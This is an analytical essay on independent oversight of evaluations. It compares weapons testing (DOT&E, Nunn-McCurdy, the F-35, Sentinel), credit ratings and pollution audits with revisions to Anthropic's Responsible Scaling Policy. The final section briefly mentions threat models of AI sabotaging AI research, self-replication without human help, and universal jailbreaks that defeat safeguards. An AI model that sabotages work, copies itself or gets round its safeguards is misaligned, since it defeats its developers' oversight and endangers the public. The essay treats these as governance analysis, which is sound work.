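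Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the services to test their own weapons properly. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lawmakers recall the scandals of the time, including rifles that jammed in Vietnam and the poor test results of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice (MeriTalk, *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*).

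The services' own test agencies still run most of the trials. For major programs, the director approves the test plans, watches the trials and writes a separate evaluation. By law, the Pentagon can't take a major program beyond low-rate production until the Secretary and the defense committees in Congress have received that evaluation, but it doesn't have to be favorable. The director can delay the production decision by refusing to approve an inadequate test plan, but can't veto it once the test is done.

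### A cost limit and a movable baseline

Congress wrote a separate pass criterion for cost in the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982. It uses unit cost, which is the program's cost divided by the number of weapons. One measure of unit cost includes development and construction, and the other counts only procurement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a breach is currently "significant" if either measure rises 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one, and "critical" at 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original. The Pentagon must tell Congress about both kinds, but only a critical breach puts the program at risk of cancellation.

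Suppose the Pentagon plans to buy 100 aircraft for $10 billion, or $100 million each. The estimate then rises to $124 million. That is 24% over the baseline, a significant breach but not a critical one. The program is restructured around the new figure, which becomes the current baseline. If the same thing happens twice more, the unit cost reaches

$100 million × 1.24³ ≈ $191 million

The cost has nearly doubled, though no single increase was large enough for a critical breach. If the estimate is also compared with the original baseline, the breach becomes critical when the estimate reaches $150 million, during the second increase.

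Real programs reset their baselines even more often. GAO counted 14 new baselines for the F/A-22 fighter since 1992. In its report to Congress for 2003, the Pentagon said the aircraft's unit cost had fallen by 0.33%, but that covered only the four months since the latest reset. Over 143 months, the unit cost had risen by 72%. The cost of a Marine Corps helicopter upgrade had fallen by 1% over 20 months but doubled over 87 months. Of the 81 programs the Pentagon reported on that year, 49 had reset their baselines more than once.

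Most of this was legitimate. GAO acknowledged that managers need a realistic plan once the old one has become unachievable, and that measuring progress against the old plan would be of little use to them. To let Congress see both figures, GAO recommended that the Pentagon also report growth since the first full baseline, and the Pentagon agreed.

In the defense act for fiscal year 2006, Congress made growth over the original baseline count as a breach. Eleven programs that had been within the limits immediately had significant breaches. But the act also let the Pentagon replace some programs' original estimates with current ones, which gave the most relief to the programs with the worst records. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the F-22A and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50% over their original baselines, but neither overrun counted as a breach because of this rule. The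 Pentagon can still revise an original baseline, but only after a critical breach.

Unit cost can also mislead in the other direction. When the Pentagon cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. Unit cost still rose by 17%, because the same development costs were spread over fewer bombs, and the program breached the limit. Congress later softened the consequences for critical breaches that result mainly from a genuine change in the quantity needed.

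### What happens after a critical breach

Since 2009, the law has presumed that a program will be terminated if its cost growth passes a critical threshold. Under the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, the Secretary of Defense must reassess the program and terminate it unless he certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program matters more than the programs that will lose funding to pay for it, and that its managers can control further cost growth.

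These conditions set no upper limit on cost. A program that has doubled in price can pass if the Pentagon needs it enough and the new estimate is honest. The 25% and 50% thresholds therefore serve as alarms, after which the department applies a different, much more flexible test to its own program.

The department rarely cancels its own programs, even after a critical breach. There were 24 such breaches from 2007 to 2015. A 2016 Congressional Research Service review names only four programs that the Pentagon had cancelled after a critical breach since 2001. A watchdog's fact sheet, *Amend the Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight of Major Defense Acquisition*, objects that the Secretary can reinstate a program no matter how over budget or late it is.

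The law may help control costs even though few programs are cancelled, because managers who fear a breach may work harder to keep costs down. They may also change a program just to avoid a breach. The manager of one attack helicopter program reportedly said that it had cut its planned purchase from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. Breaches averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997, but 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Better cost estimates could explain the drop, but so could tighter budgets and fewer new programs.

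### The F-35: production before the production decision

The F-35 passed Milestone B in October 2001, when the Pentagon expected to buy 2,866 aircraft at about $81 million each, including development. The Pentagon began ordering production aircraft in 2007, before most of the flight tests. It planned to overlap development with production because it expected computer modelling to catch most design faults. Starting production early would also let it replace aging fighters sooner and keep the factory and its suppliers busy.

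In 2010 the Pentagon reported that the F-35 had critically breached its cost limit. Adjusted for inflation, the procurement cost of each aircraft was at least 57% above the 2001 baseline. The Pentagon certified the program to continue but rescinded its Milestone B approval, then restored it in March 2012 with a new baseline of 2,457 aircraft at about $161 million each, including inflation. By then it had ordered dozens of them. Frank Kendall, who was about to become the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

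Formal operational testing of the F-35 began in December 2018, after Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 350 aircraft. The test office insisted on trials in a simulator because no test range could reproduce the dense air defenses the aircraft was supposed to defeat. The simulator was years late, and the trials ended only in September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on March 12, 2024, about 12 years later than planned in 2001.

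By then, Lockheed had delivered almost 1,000 F-35s to the United States and its allies. American forces had about 630, roughly a quarter of their planned total. The factory was already building close to its planned peak of 156 a year, so approval barely changed output. In practice, officials had already decided to build the F-35 in quantity through annual orders that were each officially "low-rate".

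Everyone obeyed the letter of the rule. The test office did its job, and the report reached Congress before the decision. But the checkpoint applied only to activity under one label, and the activity it was supposed to control went ahead under another. In the same way, AI developers could comply with a strict test for public release after they had already given the model to thousands of selected customers as a "preview".

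Stopping the F-35 program at the end would also have been nearly impossible. Air forces expecting the aircraft had trained pilots, rebuilt bases and retired older planes. If a bad report had come in 2008, the Pentagon would have lost a few aircraft and some time. By 2024, the test office had reported for years that the F-35 was less reliable than the services required, but the realistic choices were to repair the weak points or accept them.

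### Sentinel: a breach, a certification and a missing approval

The Air Force's Sentinel missile is meant to replace the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has been kept in silos for over 50 years. The program passed Milestone B in September 2020 on the assumption that much of the old infrastructure could be reused. Later analysis found that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Officials blame the program's troubles on infrastructure construction rather than the missile.

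In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach in the Sentinel missile program. The Pentagon's review ended that July with an estimated cost increase of 81%, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop Checks Off Sentinel Milestones While Still Working on Program Restructure* also reports. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the cost of a modified program at about $140.9 billion, compared with nearly $160 billion for the original design. Dividing $140.9 billion by 1.81 gives a starting estimate of about $78 billion.

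The Pentagon certified the program anyway and rescinded its Milestone B approval. Under the U.S. Code, such a program needs a new milestone approval before it can sign new contracts or extend old ones. But the decision authority may allow contract work it considers necessary to restructure the program without wasting resources, so losing the approval did not stop Sentinel. In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* listed motor tests, a command center under construction and work about to start on a prototype silo.

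In spring 2025, less than a year after certification, the Air Force decided to build new silos for the whole force instead of refurbishing the old ones. By October 2026 it was planning 450 of them, was considering buying land for up to 120, and had begun a new environmental review. Certification requires a reasonable cost estimate, but the plan behind that estimate has since changed substantially. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) calls the actual cost uncertain and gives $141 billion as a minimum.

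Program managers dismissed GAO's concerns as out of date, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026). Breaking Defense reported that they had also moved the new Milestone B decision from mid-2027 to the second half of 2026. The new cost figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On December 5, 2026, the program was still waiting for approval, though an official described it as near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

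The Pentagon's strongest argument is the harm that wrongly stopping the program would cause. GAO expects that the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III running until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, and that parts for test flights will be hard to manage. If the country keeps land-based nuclear missiles, it will eventually need a replacement. Even so, the breach gave the Air Force a reason to fix the silo design and reconsider requirements that it should have examined before 2020. The new approval will set a baseline that already includes the 81% growth, so future growth may look modest. Congress should ask for growth measured against both the original and the new baseline, as GAO recommended 20 years ago.

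### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the test office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

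The order cut the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 people beforehand, 82 of them civilians. GAO found that authorized civilian posts, including vacant ones, fell from 126 to 30. The order also ended support from an outside research institute that managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to those data for about two months.

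GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The number of programs on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173. Some of the programs removed may not have needed much oversight, but the lawmakers asked in their letter whether the list was cut because the office had fewer staff, and whether the services or contractors helped choose which programs to remove.

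*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes former senior defense officials who thought the cuts could speed up the fielding of weapons but weaken independent oversight. In August 2026 the lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had still produced no analysis to justify the cuts. They also reported that all of the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by July 31. Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job, and the lawmakers read GAO's audit as showing that the Pentagon was not complying.

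The joint council also lost its role of validating the services' requirements. Pentagon leaders ordered an end to that process in August 2025, and a new board now tries to match money to the most pressing joint problems. Congress put much of the change into law in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*, the act removed "bureaucratic validation of service requirements" from the council's duties.

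The argument for the change was speed. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* says that a new capability can take more than a decade to arrive, by which time the threat has changed and the technology is outdated. GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the requirements process took too long. The drawback is that a service can now both write and approve most of its own requirements, and nobody outside it has to ask whether another service already has such a weapon or whether the two could work together. Losing the council probably matters less than losing experienced testers, because the council validated nearly everything and so was a weak check.

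Sentinel is part of the same trend toward giving fewer people authority. A single general now oversees the Air Force's most important programs and can settle trade-offs among requirements, acquisition and infrastructure. This should speed up decisions and make it clear who is accountable for them. It also gives an official responsible for delivering a weapon more say over what the weapon must do.

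### Does a tester without a veto matter?

Even if the decision-maker would approve a weapon whatever the tests showed, the report can still affect what other people do. Congress can withhold money, engineers can fix a fault they might otherwise have ignored, and commanders can avoid relying on the weapon in situations where it fails.

The Sergeant York is the best example. The Army wanted the gun, and production was already under way. In 1985, after operational tests that the new office had monitored, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that the gun was only marginally better than existing weapons and cancelled it, after about $1.8 billion had been spent. The office's director had no power to stop the program, but he and his staff could give Weinberger, who did have that power, evidence from people whose jobs did not depend on the gun's success.

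The F-35 program provides weaker evidence of the test office's value. In its annual report for 2012, the office disclosed that the program planned to lower the Air Force version's required turning performance from 5.3 to 4.6 times the force of gravity. Few people outside the program would otherwise have known about the plan. The disclosure didn't stop the change, but it gave Congress and the public a chance to object.

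A veto would strengthen the tester, but the tester has reason to be too cautious because it gets blamed when a bad weapon passes and seldom when a good one arrives late. An elected government may also have good reason to use an imperfect weapon in a war. It seems better to leave the decision with an official who answers for both kinds of error, as long as that official cannot control the tester's budget, its access to data or the publication of its findings.

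US law still requires an evaluation before a weapon enters full-rate production, but one memo removed most of the civilian posts in the office that writes the evaluation. An AI evaluator whose contract the developer can cancel would be just as vulnerable, even if its report had to be finished before release.

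## Credit ratings and pollution audits: judges paid by those they judge

Credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have long worked for the companies they judge, which can take their business elsewhere. Both are separate from those companies, so their record helps show whether that kind of independence is enough. A rating agency writes its own pass criteria, measures a bond against them and decides the rating. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat only measure pollution, while the state regulator enforces the limit and decides what to do about plants that exceed it.

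### Issuer-pays and ratings shopping

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began to charge the issuer, the company selling the bonds. This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, lets every investor see a rating for free, but the agency's customer is now the party that wants a high rating.

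The conflict is sharpest for bonds backed by pools of loans. To make a commercial mortgage-backed security, a bank pools loans on offices, shops and hotels and sells bonds that the loan payments will repay. The bonds at the bottom absorb the first losses, protecting those at the top. The top bonds' credit enhancement is the share of the pool that can be lost before they lose anything. If an agency requires 20% enhancement for its best rating, AAA, the issuer can sell $80 million of AAA bonds from a $100 million pool. If the agency requires 14.5%, the issuer can sell $85.5 million. The issuer prefers the lower requirement because AAA bonds fetch the highest prices.

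In his *Initial Decision* (2017) on a former rating executive, James Grimes, an administrative judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described how issuers choose rating agencies. An issuer shows its loans to several agencies, which take about two weeks to study a sample and say how much credit enhancement they would require. The issuer then typically hires two and tends to pick those that require the least, a practice known as ratings shopping.

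Shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose five agencies study the same pool and ask for enhancement of 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24% for a AAA rating. The issuer hires the first two and builds the deal with 18%, enough to satisfy both. Investors see two AAA ratings and never learn that the other three agencies wanted more.

An agency that keeps losing contracts may also loosen its criteria to win them back, which researchers call catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found signs of this before the 2008 financial crisis in ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds backed by pools of debt such as corporate loans or mortgage bonds. Agencies raised ratings above their own models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA bonds rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one,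 so a second rating from a competing agency gave investors little protection.

The usual defence of having issuers pay for ratings is that agencies need to protect their reputations. An agency will lose investors' trust if bonds it rated AAA default, and issuers have no use for a rating that investors ignore. But the agency collects its fee now and the defaults may take years, by which time the people who won the business may have left.

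### Standard & Poor's changes a formula

On January 21, the SEC (2015) announced three orders penalizing Standard & Poor's (S&P) over its mortgage ratings. These were the SEC's first enforcement actions against a major rating firm. The most serious order concerned a change to one formula.

S&P had published criteria in June 2009 that set enhancement for AAA bonds at 19% for a typical pool, which it considered enough for the bonds to survive another Great Depression. To predict which loans would default, it estimated each property's income in hard times and divided that by the yearly payments on the loan. It calculated the payments by multiplying the loan amount by a percentage called a loan constant. The criteria listed a constant for each type of property, such as 8.25% for offices. These constants were usually higher than the borrowers' actual rates. From March 2010, S&P used whichever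 was higher for each loan.

In December 2010 the group that rated these deals began to use an average of the two instead. Take an invented office loan of $10 million with an actual constant of 6.25%, on a building that would earn $750,000 a year in hard times. With the published constant, the payments are $825,000 and the ratio of income to payments is

750,000 / 825,000 ≈ 0.91

The income does not cover the payments, so the model predicts a default if the building is also worth less than the loan. Using the average constant of 7.25% instead cuts the payments to $725,000 and raises the ratio of income to payments to about 1.03. The model then no longer predicts a default during the loan's term, although the building and the borrower are the same. As with the F-35's combat radius, the method of measurement changed under the same stated standard.

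The SEC found that in July 2011 S&P gave a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with 14.5% credit enhancement, when its earlier method would have required about 20%. S&P rated six deals with the new formula and issued preliminary ratings on two more. Its report to investors on each of the six contained more than 40 ratios calculated with the old, stricter formula and none calculated with the new one. On at least four deals, it gave the issuers the ratios from the new formula. Investors got a vague statement that S&P would "consider both" constants, which was equally true of the old method.

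Three internal teams at S&P should have caught this. One was reviewing the group's model, but the group changed the formula during the review and never handed over the new version. Another received an anonymous email in January 2011 alleging that the group was using the averages to make S&P more competitive, and did not investigate properly. The third knew that the group was considering a change but did not notice the one it made. Investors eventually asked why the cushion under the July bonds was so thin. Senior managers then looked into it and withdrew the two preliminary ratings.

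S&P had earned about $7 million from the six completed deals. It paid $42 million to settle this order, admitted the main facts and agreed not to rate new deals of this kind for a year. The three orders together cost it more than $58 million, and it paid another $19 million to the states of New York and Massachusetts.

### Was it done to win business?

S&P's share of this market had not recovered after the financial crisis, and some of its staff blamed its conservative criteria. The SEC's enforcement director said that S&P had loosened them "to obtain business". In the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015), his staff alleged that Barbara Duka, who ran the rating group, ordered the change because S&P was losing assignments, and that the change cut the required credit enhancement by 25% to 60%.

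After hearing evidence over nine days, Grimes disagreed about the motive. He found no evidence that Duka had changed the method for any reason except that she believed the change was analytically justified. He held her responsible only for negligently failing to make sure that investors were told, and ordered her to pay $7,500. The SEC reassigned the case after the Supreme Court ruled on how the SEC appointed its judges. NYU SEED's database entry on the case, *Defendant Name*, lists the same penalty in the final order of December 2018.

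Outsiders can seldom establish motive much more clearly than this, but thresholds can drift without any plan to deceive. A rating agency that is losing contracts may find real flaws in its criteria, but mostly flaws that make the criteria too strict. A developer that rechecks a test only after its model does badly may be selective in the same way.

S&P's own rules made the change easier. It had a formal process for changing criteria, but its guidelines exempted "interpretations" of them in particular circumstances, according to the SEC's *Order Denying Division of Enforcement's Motion for Partial Summary Disposition* (2015). Duka maintained that a senior criteria officer had interpreted the criteria to allow the average. According to the SEC's staff, the officer denied approving broad use of the average, and Duka kept no record of their meeting. Staff who can avoid a review by calling a change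 an interpretation will be tempted to do so.

### Evidence to fit a target

After withdrawing the ratings, S&P lost much of its business in this market. It tried to return in 2012 with new criteria that targeted about 20% enhancement for AAA bonds in a typical deal. This time it published a proposal for comment. It also published a study suggesting that losses on commercial mortgages in conditions like the Great Depression would average about 20%.

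The SEC found that the senior employee who did the study had first estimated losses above 50%, and that his completed analysis gave about 29.5%. He wrote in his notes that he was "not sure of justification" for the 20% figure. After discussions with the rating group, he changed an assumption about how long defaulted loans took to resolve, and the result then supported 20%. The published analysis left out defaulted loans that took more than three years to resolve, many of which had the worst losses. It also included mortgages from as early as 1900, many of which the Depression did not affect.

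If losses reached 29.5%, a $100 million pool with 20% enhancement would lose $9.5 million more than its $20 million cushion could absorb, and holders of the $80 million of AAA bonds would lose about 12% of their money. The analyst complained to a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch". S&P settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $15 million and retracted the article. By then it had used the criteria to rate about 25 deals.

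Public consultation didn't prevent this because commenters could not see the earlier estimates. An AI developer could likewise publish a threshold with a supporting study and leave out the analyses that pointed to a stricter threshold.

The third order involved a change that S&P staff widely considered correct. In August 2012 S&P published assumptions for checking its existing ratings of home-loan bonds. For one class of older loans, it assumed that a default would cost 40% of the loan. Staff soon decided this was too harsh for loans with short repayment periods, and on about 150 deals they usually used 20%. The SEC found that they relied on a clause that allowed extra analysis in limited circumstances, and disclosed the change only patchily. S&P reported the problem itself and paid $1 million, according to SEC Actions, a lawyer's blog. S&P didn't publish a full explanation until September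 2014, even though most of those involved agreed on the substance. A formal process therefore also has to be fast enough for people to use it.

In all three orders, the SEC punished S&P for a gap between what it did and what it had published, or for poor controls and records. US law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so it did not punish S&P for having lenient criteria. If S&P had openly adopted the average in 2010, the SEC would have had little to object to. Investors could then have refused to buy the bonds, as some might have done in July 2011. People endangered by an AI system often have no such choice, so disclosure alone protects them less.

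### Adjustments beyond the model

The S&P orders cover a few dozen new deals and one firm. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for a wider pattern in 916 CDOs by comparing the share of each deal that a leading agency rated AAA with the share that its main model supported. In a 2009 draft, they reported that the agency's adjustments went upward in 84% of cases and on average added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. For a $500 million deal, that is about $60 million of extra AAA bonds.

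The deals that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments. In the bottom fifth, the model supported AAA ratings for an average of 42.6% of each deal, and adjustments raised this to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. Griffin and Tang also found that 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs from before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. Together, the two problems left the average AAA bond with the protection that the agency's standards required for BBB, several grades lower.

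The agencies reply that a rating is a committee's judgement and a model is only one input. This is reasonable. The SEC's rules allow a rating to differ from the model's result if the agency records why. Judgement can also catch what a formula misses, such as a deal designed to just pass. The banks that designed CDOs could build such deals because they had free access to the agencies' software. In 2008 S&P's president told Congress that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts and that virtually nobody had foreseen the collapse.

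But most adjustments raised ratings, whereas good judgement should have lowered many of them if banks were designing deals to exploit the model. Experienced managers, insurance and other protections did not explain the increases. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which would be surprising if the committees had useful information that the model left out. The study cannot show what any committee was thinking, and the crisis hit riskier deals hardest. Still, the findings are a good reason to publish the model's result next to the final rating, so that investors can see how much of the rating rests on judgement.

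### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Gujarat's pollution audits show what happens when someone other than the judge sets the pass mark. Rating agencies' failures can't show this, because the agencies write the criteria they apply. Since a court order in 1996, industrial plants with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution board. Private auditors visit, measure pollution in the air and water, and report their readings. The limits are the same whoever does the measuring, but each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

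Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test an alternative over two years. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, meant to cover the cost of a proper audit. Engineers from independent technical colleges visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

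Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney gas, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors chose readings that would let the plant pass.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for plants assigned to them than for plants that had hired them. These were the same people using the same instruments, so differences in skill or character cannot explain the gap.

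The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The researchers used independent measurements, so the drop was not a product of the auditors' own reports. Most likely, the worst polluters expected the board to punish them once it had readings it could trust.

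That explanation depends on a regulator willing to act, because more measurement does little unless it leads to serious consequences for the worst polluters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports on another Gujarat experiment, in which the board inspected some plants more than twice as often as others. The board cited more violations, but it did not find more extreme polluters or impose more of its harshest penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

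### Which change made the difference?

The audit experiment changed four things for the same plants, so it cannot separate their effects. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, and central payment removes the auditor's fear of losing a fee. Repeat measurements make it riskier to report a false reading, while accuracy pay gives auditors a financial reason to report the true one. The higher fee may also have helped by paying for work that auditors had previously skipped. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so the two years can be compared, but that is much weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. If a regulator copied only random assignment, auditors would have no reason to please the plant but could also lack a reason to visit it.

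Pollution audits are also easier to check than credit ratings. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again within weeks, but nobody can check a prediction about a depression until one arrives. Tests of AI models fall somewhere in between. A second laboratory can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it cannot quickly check whether the developer's threshold corresponds to a tolerable amount of harm.

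In 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment from Senator Al Franken under which a board would have chosen the agency that gave each complex deal its first credit rating. The final law replaced this with a study and left the decision to the SEC, which has not adopted the system. Opponents worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. Assignment would have removed much of S&P's reason to loosen its criteria, but each agency would still have written its own, so an issuer's result would have depended partly on which agency it was assigned. Similar proposals now exist for assigning evaluators to AI companies.

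## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company revises its own thresholds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes its own pass criteria, tests its own models against them and decides whether to go ahead. A credit rating agency, by comparison, is at least a separate company from the bank whose bonds it rates. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a framework, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It has issued nine versions, with dated notes on what it changed, so outsiders can follow how its thresholds moved as its models improved.

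### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote the first version of the policy to address dangers that no model yet posed. Anthropic (2026) describes the approach as a set of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail and leaving ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

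Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a halt if a model failed. The company could deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

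Anthropic hoped that the prospect of a halt would push its staff to build safeguards in time and that other companies would copy the idea. Both happened to some extent. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

### Who decides now

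Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, took effect on July 8, 2026. Under the policy, the company's own experts assess the risks from its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic created to protect its public mission.

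The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. The trust has no veto. One employee, the officer, helps to write the criteria, makes judgement calls about what they mean, and helps to decide whether Anthropic has met them. At Standard & Poor's, the power to interpret criteria gave staff a way around the formal process for changing them.

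Anthropic has added some checks on these two executives. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk relative to competitors' models. This requirement is sensible because a company can easily stretch such an argument. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees see the full text. About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

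The trust's independence has limits. The founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing.

### The changes, by date

The table sets the main changes to the thresholds, tests and security standard beside what Anthropic knew when it made them.

| Date and version | Change | What Anthropic knew at the time |
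|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 (2.0) | Demotes autonomous replication from a trigger to a checkpoint; replaces pre-specified tests with a reasoned case; adds a threshold for AI research | It judged its models to be below the harmful thresholds, and had missed some of its own testing rules |
| March 31, 2025 (2.1) | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for help to state weapons programs; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | It had said in February that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards |
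| May 14, 2025 (2.2) | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | It was eight days from activating that standard |
| February 24, 2026 (3.0) | Removes the lower AI research threshold and the general commitment to pause | It had said two weeks earlier that the lower threshold was hard to rule out |
| April 2, 2026 (3.1) | Defines the remaining AI research threshold by the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had told it that the wording was ambiguous |
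| May 26, 2026 (3.3) | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and slower studies were inconclusive |
| July 8, 2026 (3.4) | Narrows the AI research threshold again | It was a week from the cut-off date for its next Risk Report |

Some of these changes, such as the new thresholds of 2024 and 2025, made the policy stricter. Anthropic said it revised the wording in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now applies to a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

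### October 2024: a reasoned case replaces fixed tests

One of the original triggers for ASL-3 was a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster work on safeguards but no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the trigger while still learning about the threat, and now thought these abilities did not call for ASL-3 at the levels it had first set.

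The same version replaced pre-specified tests with a requirement that Anthropic make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be needlessly strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. These objections are reasonable because the science is young. The new rule is also stricter in one respect, since the company has to argue that a model is safe and can't rely on a list of passed tests. But a developer that makes its case after seeing the results can choose which ones to emphasize, a freedom that a drug company gives up in its analysis plan.

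Anthropic also admitted to four lapses under the old version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It changed the tasks in its autonomy test without changing the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required, which was large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up.

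Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for reporting them unprompted. In two cases, however, it relaxed the rule it had broken, perhaps rightly, after finding that it could not comply. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and it replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates.

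### May 2025: insiders leave the security standard

ASL-3 security is supposed to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The standard already did not cover theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude theft by any sophisticated insider or any employee whom a state had compromised. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

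Anthropic's stated reason was that these thefts were not the main danger. A biological disaster would most likely require large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, could give them that access, and Anthropic thought this was more likely than theft. Few employees had the skill to steal the weights, so in its view they added little risk. For AI research, the danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

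This argument is partly convincing, although a single employee who stole the weights could publish them, letting anybody run the model without safeguards. The timing also counts against the change, because Anthropic had expected since February that it might need the standard soon, so by May it had a good idea of which parts it could meet. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who later led the rewrite of the policy, has written that colleagues disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorized access. He thinks stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

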